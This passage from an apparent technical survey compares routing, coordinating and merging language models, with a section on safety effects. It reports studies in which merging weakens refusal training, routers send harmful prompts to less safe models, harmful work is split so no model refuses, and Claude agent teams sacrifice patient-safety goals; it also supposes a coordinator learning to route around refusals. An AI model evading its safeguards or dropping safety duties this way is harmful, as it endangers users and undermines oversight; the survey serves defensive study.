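where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. If an agent's summary leaves out a date, the next agent can't recover it from the summary. The inequality guarantees only that an ideal reader of C does at least as well as an ideal reader of M. Real models can lose track of a long, cluttered context, and a good division of labour may then help.

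In 2025, Wenzhe Li and colleagues introduced Self-MoA, which works like Mixture-of-Agents except that all the answers come from the single strongest model. They matched the two methods by number of answers rather than number of tokens. Self-MoA won by 6.6 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions. They attribute the result to weaker models lowering the average quality of the answers in Mixture-of-Agents. Nielsen and colleagues suspected the same cause when Mixture-of-Agents did badly in their tests of the Conductor.

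Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026), in *GVS5H*, had one model coordinate copies of itself without any training. One copy acts as manager and writes a plan, then hands out one task at a time for up to ten rounds. Each worker starts with an empty context and reads the plan, notes and current program from shared files. The test used 100 recent hard problems from LiveCodeBench, five times over, with costs given per run of 100:

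| Model | One call | With manager | Cost, one call | Cost, with manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.8% | 92.4% | $18.95 | $47.82 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 84.2% | 93.0% | $2.73 | $5.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.4% | 92.0% | $3.46 | $15.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.4% | 81.2% | $0.41 | $1.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.8% | 88.0% | $3.41 | $11.71 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.4% | – | $61.11 | – |

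Gao and colleagues tested the same model with and without a manager, on the same problems and with the same output limit per call, but the budgets weren't equal because the manager roughly tripled the total number of tokens. They also compared cheap models that had a manager with expensive models working alone. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with a manager matched Fable 5 for 9 percent of the cost (its 2.6-point lead could be chance), and Luna with a manager matched Terra for less than half the cost.

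The manager also had an advantage on 73 of the 100 problems, because the system ran each new program on the problem's public test cases and reported failures to the manager, while the single call got no such feedback. A fairer baseline would use the $5.76 that Flash-Next cost with a manager to buy two independent programs per problem and keep one that passed the public tests. Part of Qwen3.8-27B's large gain also came from the output limit, since 35 of its 500 single calls ended without any code. In runs with an earlier version of the system, some models didn't improve or got worse.

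### What other models can add

The strongest reply to these studies is that they divide work among copies of one model, whereas a learned coordinator can call models with different knowledge. Tran and Kiela's inequality doesn't cover that case. If Gemini's weights encode a fact that GPT-5's don't, Gemini's message can add information because it isn't computed from anything in GPT-5's context.

Repeated sampling can't replace that either. If a worker always fails the same questions, sampling it five times won't help, but a different worker may solve some of them. Extra samples help when failures are due to chance, as in the coin example, while mixed pools help when workers consistently differ in which questions they can solve.

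There is some evidence for such differences. The Conductor, for example, scored about five points lower on GPQA Diamond when GPT-5 was its only worker. The budget objection hardly applies to routers that call one worker per question, such as Avengers-Pro. ToolOrchestra's coordinator cost less than GPT-5 with basic tools, so extra spending can't explain its small lead.

This evidence does not settle whether a trained coordinator using several companies' models outperforms the best of those models managing copies of itself on the same budget. TRINITY, the Conductor and Fugu-Ultra would be the natural systems to test, with both sides getting the same tools, test feedback and total budget.

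### New workers, new questions and silent updates

A coordinator's knowledge of its workers goes out of date. Adding a worker to TRINITY or the Conductor requires further training, whereas a lookup router needs only the new worker's results on the router's stored questions.

Universal Model Routing, a method that Wittawat Jitkrittum and colleagues proposed in 2025, makes this cheaper by describing each worker by its results on a small set of test questions. In its simplest form it has three steps:

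1. Sort a large set of questions into clusters by similarity. This needs no answers from any worker.
2. Run the new worker on some graded questions from each cluster. Its success rates, one per cluster, are its description.
3. For each new question, find the cluster and pick the worker with the highest success rate there, minus λ times its cost.

If a new worker succeeds on 70 percent of one cluster of questions and 40 percent of another, the router can immediately use it for the first kind. Describing workers this coarsely seems to reduce performance only slightly. On fixed pools, Lu and colleagues found that the clustering version averaged 76.8 percent, compared with 77.0 percent for the best router.

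However, small samples limit how finely it can choose between workers. With 20 questions in a cluster, a worker with a true success rate of 70 percent will typically score about ten points too high or too low. Reducing that error to three points takes about 230 questions per cluster, or nearly 15,000 for 64 clusters. A few test questions are therefore enough to show that a new worker is bad at mathematics, but not which of two good workers is slightly better.

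A worker's record may not apply to new kinds of question. Li trained routers on one RouterBench dataset and tested them on others. Nearest neighbours lost 2.6 points, linear regression 3.3, the small neural network 4.2 and a matrix-factorization router 6.7. RouterArena's results contradict this for nearest neighbours, so the method's robustness probably depends on whether its store contains similar questions. A router can measure each question's distance to its nearest neighbours and use the strongest worker when they are too far away.

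Rewording even a familiar question can change which worker receives it. When Lu and colleagues added typos, synonyms and paraphrases to 420 RouterArena questions, the commercial routers and several academic ones often switched workers. The test didn't measure whether both workers would have answered correctly, in which case switching does little harm.

Silent updates are harder to notice, because a provider can change a closed model without changing its name. Results can also depend on which server handles a request. Gao and colleagues found that OpenRouter's choice of server was the largest source of variation between their runs, and switched to one fixed server per model for their main results. An operator can watch for such changes by regularly asking each worker the same graded questions. With 200 questions and a success rate of 80 percent, the score has a margin of error of about six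 points, so the operator would notice a ten-point drop but could easily miss a three-point drop. The operator could also miss a large drop on one kind of question if the test included only a few of that kind.

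## What combining models does to safety training

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests and to avoid causing harm in other ways. Merging can weaken this training because it changes the models' weights. A coordinator does not change its workers' weights, but it controls which worker receives a request and how much of the task that worker is given. Both can affect whether any model refuses.

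### One bad parent

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) found in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* that merging a badly aligned model with well-aligned ones can make the result less safe. Later work suggests that the damage depends on the size of each parent model's task vector.

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model. One learned to grade how harmful a medical prompt is on a four-point scale. The other learned to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They then merged the two with equal weights:

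| Model | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered | Harm graded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.7% | 92.9% | 0.3% |
| Harm-grading parent | 0.8% | 100.0% | 77.0% |
| Refusing parent | 88.0% | 73.8% | 0.8% |
| Plain average | 81.1% | 81.0% | 12.7% |
| TIES | 82.2% | 74.3% | 0.6% |
| DARE with TIES | 85.3% | 72.9% | 0.8% |

In this merge, a parent that almost never refused did little damage to refusals. The refusing parent had trained on about 262,000 examples, compared with 9,000 for the other parent, and the refusing parent's task vector was four to five times as large in every layer. When the two parents' changes to a weight had opposite signs, the refusing parent's sign prevailed 73.5 percent of the time.

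Choudhary and colleagues then retrained the refusing parent on only 9,000 examples. It refused 77.0 percent of jailbreaks on its own, but the model merged by plain averaging refused 58.8 percent and the one merged by DARE with TIES only 29.2 percent. So the parent that didn't refuse lowered refusals much more when the refusing parent's changes were smaller. That other parent is a harm-grading model that answers a jailbreak with a grade, which counts as not refusing, so this isn't quite a test of a malicious parent.

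The merged models also lost nearly all their ability to grade harm, scoring below the 25 percent expected from guessing. A developer who tested only refusals would have missed this. Inspecting the network might not have revealed it either, because every merge kept at least about half of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that harm grading relied on.

### One safety specialist among five

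A more common case is a safety specialist merged with models trained for other purposes. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, merged five versions of Qwen 3.5, trained for mathematics, code, following instructions, several languages and safety. They measured refusals on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and accuracy on the other four skills. These are the results for the four-billion-weight model, with each specialist trained for the usual length of time:

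| Merging method | Harmful requests refused | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 25.5% | 48.1% |
| Greedy soup | 23.0% | 56.3% |
| Task arithmetic | 42.0% | 58.2% |
| TIES | 53.5% | 51.1% |
| DARE with TIES | 53.5% | 51.5% |

If a weight changed in only one of five models, an equal average keeps a fifth of that change, whereas TIES can keep all of it. Kozodoi and colleagues suspect that safety training mostly affects weights that did not change in the other specialists. If so, this would explain the higher refusal rate of TIES.

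The greedy soup added specialists based on accuracy alone, so it may have left out the safety specialist for lowering the score. That could explain its low refusal rate, and developers who choose merges by accuracy alone risk the same result.

Training the specialists three times as long raised the TIES merge's refusal rate to 68.5 percent but lowered the plain average merge's rate to 17.0 percent. Kozodoi and colleagues don't give the safety specialist's refusal rate, so the table compares merging methods but doesn't show how much of the safety training each method lost.

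Some developers also merge a model with its own base, the version that existed before it was trained to follow instructions. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested this with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. As the base model's share of the merge grew, scores for avoiding toxic text fell towards the base model's level, while scores for hazardous knowledge barely changed. The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk because anyone can already download the base model. That argument seems incomplete, because a merged model might follow instructions much better than the base and refuse less than the finished model, which could make it more useful for harm than either.

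### Repairing a merge

Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training, so a parent model can be unsafe without anyone intending it. *SafeMERGE* tries to repair such a model by merging in layers from a safety-aligned model only where the fine-tuned layers have drifted away from safe behaviour. It detects this drift by comparing the direction of the changes from fine-tuning with that of the changes from safety training. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues mix the changes from specialist training with those from safety training, and report safer specialists that remain useful in their fields.

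Choudhary and colleagues suggest scaling task vectors to the same length before merging, but haven't tested it. A developer who uses an automatic search to find merges could also change how the search scores them. Akiba and colleagues scored theirs only on Japanese mathematics. Also scoring whether each merge refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones would stop the search from selecting a merge that had lost either behavior.

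These repairs require access to the weights, but that access also creates a risk. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* warns that the arithmetic used to add safety training to a model can also remove it.

### Which worker receives a harmful request

Suppose worker A refuses 95 percent of harmful requests and worker B refuses 60 percent. If a router sends 70 percent of these requests to B and the rest to A, the combined system will refuse 70.5 percent, although neither worker has changed.

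*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) tested routers that chose between GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral 7B. The routers sent most harmful prompts to Mistral, probably because the prompts were short and simply worded, so they looked easy. Routing them there saved money but increased the share of harmful prompts that succeeded.

Most routers predict only quality and cost, according to *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), which treats safety-aware routing as a separate line of work. SafeRoute, for example, uses a small model to check whether a request is harmful, and a large model only for difficult cases.

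A router could instead learn to pick the worker least likely to produce harmful output. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, tested this with 44 models and 393 harmful requests, training the router on some categories of harm and testing it on others. With all 44 models available, the router's choices produced harmful output 8.2 percent of the time, compared with 11.3 percent for the single model that looked safest in training. With pools of two models, the gap averaged only 0.7 percentage points. In 82 to 91 percent of cases, the router sent every test request to the model that looked safest in training.

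Always using the safest model also has a drawback, since the least harmful of the 44 models refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

Choosing a worker in advance also does little against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model later reads. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, Bhatti and Vaddina found that even a perfect router would reduce harm by at most two points if it chose before the attack arrived. Fugu chooses again at every turn, so it could react to the injected text, but its reward for task success doesn't specifically train it to do so.

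### What a reward for success teaches about refusals

TRINITY, the Conductor and both original Fugu models learned from rewards for task success. None of these rewards distinguishes a justified refusal from a wrong answer, so a coordinator could learn to avoid workers that refuse.

Suppose worker A refuses 10 percent of computer-security tasks and solves 80 percent of the rest, or 72 percent overall. Worker B never refuses and solves 75 percent. Training then rewards the coordinator for choosing B, although A solves a larger share of the tasks it attempts. If the training tasks are harmless, A's refusals are mistakes and choosing B is reasonable. But the coordinator learns which worker suits which kind of question, and a harmful security request can look much like a harmless one, so it may send the harmful request to B as well. A coordinator that acts over several turns could also learn to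 call another worker after a refusal.

Nobody seems to have measured how training a coordinator affects its refusal of harmful requests. Sakana AI's technical report on Fugu gives task scores but no refusal rates. One could test this fairly simply by giving a trained coordinator harmful requests, along with harmless ones that resemble them, and comparing its refusal rates with those from choosing models at random from the same pool. If the trained coordinator refused fewer harmful requests, training would probably have made it less safe. One remedy would be to include harmful requests in the training set and give a reward of 1 for refusing them.

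Harmful work can be split so that each model sees only a part, even if it would refuse the whole. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) showed that combining individually safe models can enable misuse that none of them reliably enables alone. The coordinator is a natural place for a safety check because it reads the full request. But TRINITY's coordinator outputs only scores for workers and roles, so it can't refuse a request. An operator would need a separate check before it.

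### Diffusion of responsibility

Splitting a task can also make ordinary work less safe. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which every agent ran on the same Claude model. In the software tests, a project manager divided the work among eight coders.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but they couldn't meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the first goal. Even if it treated no one without sepsis, the average cost would be at least $1,445.

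Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A team's good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of its safety on another.

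Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix it when they did. The table shows how many more percentage points of sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the basic team. The last column shows what remained of that gain after accounting for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it:

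| Arrangement | Gain | Gain left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program, with permission to change any part of it. The manager wrote the document before dividing the work, and it set out the safety requirements. The document hardly changed how often agents tested the program or found harm, and seems to have worked by making their decisions more cautious. Using the safety lead and the document together was the most reliable remedy. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

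The explanation is less certain than the remedy, partly because the Claude model that labelled the agents' behaviour knew each run's final result. This may have influenced its labels, even though it had to quote evidence. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. In a third set of tests, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical aims. With Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead made the proposals more ethical than a single agent's, but most of the other models had smaller gaps to close.

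### From agent teams to trained coordinators

These teams had a prompted manager and copies of one model, whereas a trained coordinator usually calls different companies' models, often one at a time. The results probably carry over best to the Conductor and Fugu-Ultra, which also give workers separate subtasks. A worker that sees only its own subtask can't check whether the finished work is safe. TRINITY's workers read the whole conversation, so they should be less likely to miss a problem outside their part.

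TRINITY's verifier is less promising for safety than it may look. It can't change the solution itself, which makes it closer to the reviewers that didn't reliably help.

The Conductor could copy the successful remedy by giving its last worker access to every earlier step and telling it to make the result safe. Its reward does not encourage this, and would discourage it if the last worker sometimes refused or made a correct answer more cautious. An operator could instead add the step to every workflow, but no one has tested whether this would work as well with mixed models as it did with Claude teams.

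### Who receives the data and who answered

A company that runs a merged model on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to anyone. With a coordinator, the request goes to the coordinator's operator and to each outside company whose model the coordinator calls. Suppose a user asks for help with a contract, and a coordinator like TRINITY calls GPT-5 and then Claude. OpenAI receives the contract, and Anthropic receives both the contract and GPT-5's reply.

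Access lists can reduce this exposure, but they are meant to improve answers rather than protect privacy. Because Fugu-Ultra's workers share tool calls from earlier workflows, a file that GPT-5.5 opened while answering one message could reach Anthropic with the next message. Customers who need to guarantee that a supplier never receives their data have to exclude that supplier, which Sakana AI allows for the basic Fugu model.

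Finding out which model answered is harder because Fugu hides its workflows. While a task is running, Fugu-Ultra's internal record of tool calls partly shows which model answered. The technical report describes this record as part of the system's operation, not as a log for customers, so a customer who needs a log would have to ask what the company stores and for how long. Even the operator may not always know which model replied, since a supplier may pass some queries to another model, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5.2.

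Keeping the workers' names secret does have one security benefit. Bhatti and Vaddina found that an attacker who knew which model it was facing could choose a prompt injection to suit it, and that doing so lowered GPT-5.4's rate of recognising the attacks by 19.6 points. An operator could keep the names private during a task but log them, then release the log to a customer who needs to investigate a fault.

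## Coordination and merging compared

Anyone without access to the models' weights can only coordinate them. A developer who has several versions of one open-weight model can merge or coordinate them. The choice depends on hardware, how many questions the system will answer, and how often the set of models changes.

| | Coordination | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text in and out, usually through an API | All the weights |
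| Models it can combine | Almost any | In practice, versions of one model |
| Training cost | From a table of graded answers to tens of thousands of complete workflows | From almost nothing for a plain average to about a million test answers for a search |
| Cost per query | One call with a router, several with a workflow | One call |
| Delay | Slight with a router, the sum of successive steps with a workflow | Same as one model |
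| Memory | None for workers behind an API, otherwise room for every worker | One model |
| Adding a model | Test it, and retrain some coordinators | Merge and test again |
| Removing a model | Delete it from the list | Usually merge and test again |
| Offline use | Only with open-weight workers on the user's own machines | Yes |
| Dependence on suppliers | On every company whose API it calls | None once the weights are downloaded |

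### The less obvious entries

Memory matters only to users who run the models themselves. A model with seven billion weights takes about 14 GB at two bytes per weight. Keeping three such models loaded for a coordinator takes about 42 GB, while a merge of the three takes about 14 GB.

A workflow's delay depends on which steps must wait for others. Three 20-second steps take 60 seconds if they run one after another, but 40 seconds if the first two run in parallel.

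Removing a model from a merge is easy only when the merge is a plain sum of task vectors, because the developer can subtract the unwanted one. In TIES, every specialist affects which weight changes are kept, so the developer has to redo the merge. Adding models can also hurt performance, as it did in the PaLM-2 experiments. *Continual Model Routing in Evolving Model Hubs (2026)* found the same with averaging, TIES and DARE.

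A merged model also gives every user the same blend of skills. In *Orchestrating LLMs with Different Personalizations*, Zhou and colleagues trained six specialists in three opposed pairs, such as friendly and unfriendly. Choosing one from each pair gives eight possible styles, each of which needs its own merged model. Ten pairs would require 1,024 merged models, whereas a system that mixes the specialists' outputs would need only the 20 specialists.

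Independence from suppliers has a cost too, because a merged model doesn't improve when a supplier releases something better.

### Tests on the same models

Zhou and colleagues ran an early direct comparison in 2024. GPT-4 judged answers to 50 requests in each of the eight styles. Against all the other methods, mixing outputs won 62.0 percent of decided comparisons on average, and merging won 55.9 percent. For the head-to-head comparison, the published table gives two inconsistent figures, 54.6 and 52.8 percent in favour of mixing outputs. With at most 400 comparisons, either result could be due to chance. Mixing the outputs in equal shares averaged 56.5 percent, about the same as merging, so any real advantage came from the small model that set the shares for each token.

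The broadest test since then is by Feng, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo*, a software library with 26 methods for combining models. They used two pools of three models, each with seven or eight billion weights. The first pool held fine-tuned versions of one model. The second held models from three developers, which the merging methods couldn't combine. These averages, calculated from the published scores, cover general questions, mathematics, reasoning, safety and coding:

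| Method | Large models run per question | Versions of one model | Three developers' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 1 | 58.4 | 57.2 |
| Trained router | 1, plus the router | 59.0 | 52.9 |
| Graph router | 1 | 59.9 | 65.4 |
| LLM-Blender | 3, plus a ranker and a combiner | 62.6 | 65.6 |
| Average of output probabilities | 3 | 49.6 | – |
| DARE with TIES | 1 | 63.2 | – |
| Greedy soup | 1 | 64.2 | – |
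| Model Swarms | 1 | 69.3 | – |

LLM-Blender collects an answer from every model, ranks the answers, and has another model combine the best ones. Model Swarms searches for better weights by testing candidates on practice questions, so part of its lead comes from what amounts to extra training.

In the first pool, even the simpler merges beat both routers by at least three points, with no extra computation per question. This is probably because three versions of one model differ too little for a router to gain much by choosing between them. In the second pool, the graph router gained eight points over the best single model. Much of this gain came from coding, where the router scored 79 percent and the best single model scored 61 percent. Another model in the pool was probably better at coding than the one with the best overall score.

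Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *You're Hired*, found that the best method also changes with the task. They had ten fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and combined four at a time. These are the scores when the team consisted of the four models that did best alone on practice questions:

| Method | GSM8K (maths) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | MBPP (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 65.6 | 59.3 | 47.0 |
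| Prompted router | 62.8 | 43.9 | 45.2 |
| Models revise one another's drafts | 60.2 | 50.2 | 36.1 |
| DARE with TIES | 31.4 | 63.9 | 46.4 |
| LLM-Blender | 73.9 | 51.9 | 47.0 |

Merging four models that were good at math produced one that was bad at it, but on TruthfulQA, merging was the only method that beat the best single model. The choice of models mattered as much as the choice of method. When four models were picked at random, the merged model averaged 45.2 percent on GSM8K, but its score typically varied by 13 points from one set of four to the next.

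Merging did worse when the specialists differed more from one another. *FlexOlmo (2025)* compared methods on four models with seven billion weights each: a general model and three versions of it, each trained on another 50 billion tokens of mathematics, code or educational text. Over eight groups of tests, the best single model averaged 42.5 percent, a plain average of the weights 39.6, and a mixture of the models' outputs 43.4. A prompted router scored 40.0 or 40.8, depending on which model did the routing. On mathematics alone, the specialist scored 50.4 and the merge 17.5. A router preserves a specialist's ability only if it sends that specialist the questions that need it. Routing with OLMo 2 kept most of the mathematics skill (41.5), but routing with Llama 3.1 lost most of it (21.5).

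*Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used Llama specialists in mathematics, coding and instruction following. The best specialist averaged 51.2 percent over five benchmarks, while two merging methods, task arithmetic and DARE, scored 42.4 and 36.8 percent. Both merges used default settings, so their scores probably understate what merging can achieve, since searching for better settings greatly improved Akiba and colleagues' merge.

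FusionRoute, the paper's own system, scored 56.6. For each token, its router, a model with eight billion weights, picks a specialist and adjusts that specialist's prediction, so every token requires running two large models. A single model fine-tuned on the same data scored 53.6, so collaboration added three points. Sending each benchmark to its best specialist would have averaged higher, at 58.2, but that requires knowing what kind of question is being asked.

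The evidence on mixing outputs conflicts. It did badly in *MoCo*, but *DLLG (2026)* reports that it substantially outperformed merging with models of about 1.5 billion weights. Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026) also found it better than merging in *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*, which covered 256 tasks with a model of 2.8 billion weights. They measured how well the system predicted the reference text, whereas *MoCo* mostly graded finished answers, and a mixture can improve the average prediction but still make mistakes partway through a long solution.

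No direct test of this kind seems to exist for frontier models. Outsiders can't run one on closed models because they can't merge those models. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic could compare both approaches on versions of its own model, but none has published such a comparison. The results above come from models with at most about eight billion weights, and larger models tend to merge better, so the ranking could change.

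### The price of an extra correct answer

Suppose a single call costs $0.01, and a three-call workflow costs $0.03 and raises accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. On 100 questions, the workflow costs $2 more and gets 2.5 more right, so each extra correct answer costs $0.80.

| Case | Extra cost per question | Extra correct answers per 100 | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $0.02 | 2.5 | $0.80 |
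| Gain halves | $0.02 | 1.25 | $1.60 |
| Prices fall tenfold | $0.002 | 2.5 | $0.08 |
| Both | $0.002 | 1.25 | $0.16 |

The average cost per correct answer understates what the workflow's extra correct answers cost. If the single call is right 80 percent of the time, its correct answers cost 1.25 cents each and the workflow's cost 3.6 cents each, a seemingly modest increase. But each extra correct answer from the workflow costs 64 times as much as a correct answer from the single call.

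The user should also compare the workflow with other ways to spend the money. If a stronger model costs $0.02 per call and adds two points, its extra correct answers cost $0.50 each. The workflow adds only half a point more than the stronger model for another cent, or $2.00 per extra correct answer.

A merge has a different cost structure because its main expense comes before the first question. Suppose a search for a good merge costs $400 and brings the same 2.5 points, and the merged model costs a cent per call. After 20,000 questions it has produced 500 extra correct answers at $0.80 each, the same as the workflow. After a million questions, the figure is 1.6 cents. A merge therefore suits a steady stream of similar questions, and a workflow suits a small number of valuable ones. (A learned coordinator has training costs as well, which this example leaves out.)

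### What only one approach can do

A merged model can use several skills in a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. Akiba and colleagues' model could reason about mathematics and write Japanese in the same sentence. A router with the same source models would have had to choose between good mathematics in English and poor mathematics in Japanese. A workflow could have the mathematics model solve the problem and the Japanese model translate the solution, but that takes two model calls, and the translation might introduce errors.

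Because merging blends the models in every token, it can also dilute a skill. In Zhou and colleagues' example, merging a humorous specialist with a harmless one and a non-technical one may leave little of the humour.

A coordinator can have one model check another's work. A model trained by another company may not make the same mistake, whereas a merged model checks its answer with the same weights that produced it. If two models disagree and neither is clearly right, the system can pass the question to a person.

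Such a check helps only if it leads to more answers being fixed than ruined. Suppose a solver gets 80 of 100 questions right, and the checker rejects 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 4 of the 80 right ones. If revision fixes 6 of the 12 and ruins 2 of the 4, the score rises to 84. If it fixes only 1 of the 12 and ruins all 4, the score falls to 77.

Both approaches can solve problems that none of the original models solved. In *MoCo*, methods of all kinds solved an average of 18.5 percent of such problems. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence of new skills, but some of these successes must be luck, because the models sampled their answers at random. The coding figures also rest on few cases. The test had 114 problems, and the two best rates, 38.1 and 28.6 percent, match 8 and 6 problems solved out of 21.

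### Hybrids

The two approaches also work together, most easily with adapters that specialise a shared base model. The system keeps the base in memory and changes only the adapter. Researchers sometimes call routing combined with merging "MoErging", a name *SpectR (2025)* uses.

Lotfi and colleagues tested several versions with adapters. Their best method computes a new mix of the adapters' weights for each input, so it both routes and merges. It had lower prediction error than every fixed merge and every mixture of outputs. They also grouped similar adapters, merged each group, and trained a router to choose among the merged groups. The better version had lower error than all the fixed merges without retraining any adapter, but higher error than routing among adapters trained on each group's data from the start.

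Other results suggest that adapting the merge to each input recovers most of the performance a fixed merge loses. In *Fine-Grained Model Merging via Modular Expert Recombination (2026)*, separate specialist models averaged 82.0 percent over seven language tasks, calculated from the paper's scores. A plain average of their weights scored 56.1 percent and task arithmetic scored 69.7. Twin-Merging, which adapts the merge to each input, scored 80.6.

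Merging adapters separately for each prompt can add little delay. In *Local Mixtures of Experts*, Bertolissi, Hübotter and colleagues (2025) trained 100 adapters on different clusters of text, then picked and merged up to ten for each prompt. With a model of one billion weights, this took about 115 milliseconds, as long as generating 20 tokens. On Wikipedia text, the merged model predicted as well as a mixture of the ten adapters' outputs, which would have needed ten forward passes per token. On MMLU, however, merging ten adapters raised accuracy only from 48.1 to 48.7 percent. Each adapter also took 172 MB of storage, so a thousand would take 172 GB.

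*FlexOlmo* joins separately trained specialists into one mixture-of-experts network. Each specialist trains beside a frozen copy of the general model, which keeps the specialists compatible. The combined network averaged 47.8 percent on the tests described above, compared with 46.4 for a rule that used the best original model for each group of tests. An owner can withdraw a specialist by deleting it and its row in the router. But the version with eight experts uses 20 billion weights for each token, so it takes nearly three times as much computation to run as one of the original models.

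A hybrid can also work around differences in architecture. Feng and colleagues distilled up to 16 models of different kinds, each into its own copy of Qwen2.5-7B, then merged the copies. This adds a training run for each model and loses whatever the copies fail to learn.

All these systems depend on the router. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* warns that the router's quality determines whether performance on unfamiliar inputs declines gradually or collapses. A fixed merge avoids that particular risk because it has no router.

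### Three users

A hospital that must keep patient data on site can't use outside APIs, so it needs open-weight models. If it can run only one, it could try merging a medical model with a local-language model built from the same base, and use the merge if it beats the best single model on the hospital's own cases and still refuses the requests it should. If the hospital has several distinct jobs, such as writing discharge letters and assigning billing codes, adapters on a shared base look better. The job is already specified in the hospital's software, which can load the right adapter without a learned router. For decisions that could harm a patient, a second on-site model from another developer could check the first, though this would take more memory and staff would still have to review the result.

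A firm that buys API access can't merge the models, so it has to choose between a single model and a coordinator. It should start by running a few models on a sample of its own questions. If one model is best on nearly every kind of question, the only benefit a router can offer is lower cost. If different models are best on different kinds, a lookup router is a cheap first step. A workflow makes sense only where an extra correct answer is worth more than it costs. At $0.80 per extra correct answer, that may be true of checking contracts but not of sorting customer emails. Before building anything, the firm also has to decide which suppliers may see its data.

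A laboratory with many fine-tuned copies of one model has the most options. It makes sense to try merging first because it takes little compute. With 20 copies, a greedy soup takes 39 rounds of testing: one for each copy and one for each of the 19 attempts to add another. If the copies all learned the same task, the soup may be enough. If they learned different tasks and the merge loses too much, the laboratory can keep them separate and route among them. It may not need them all, since Lotfi and colleagues found that 58 of their 256 adapters weren't the best even on their own task, and that 150 of the 256 were enough to match the full set. When requests arrive with a task label, the laboratory can call the best copy for that task. If it has to release a single model for others to download, a merge is the natural choice, and the laboratory can test it against the separate copies.
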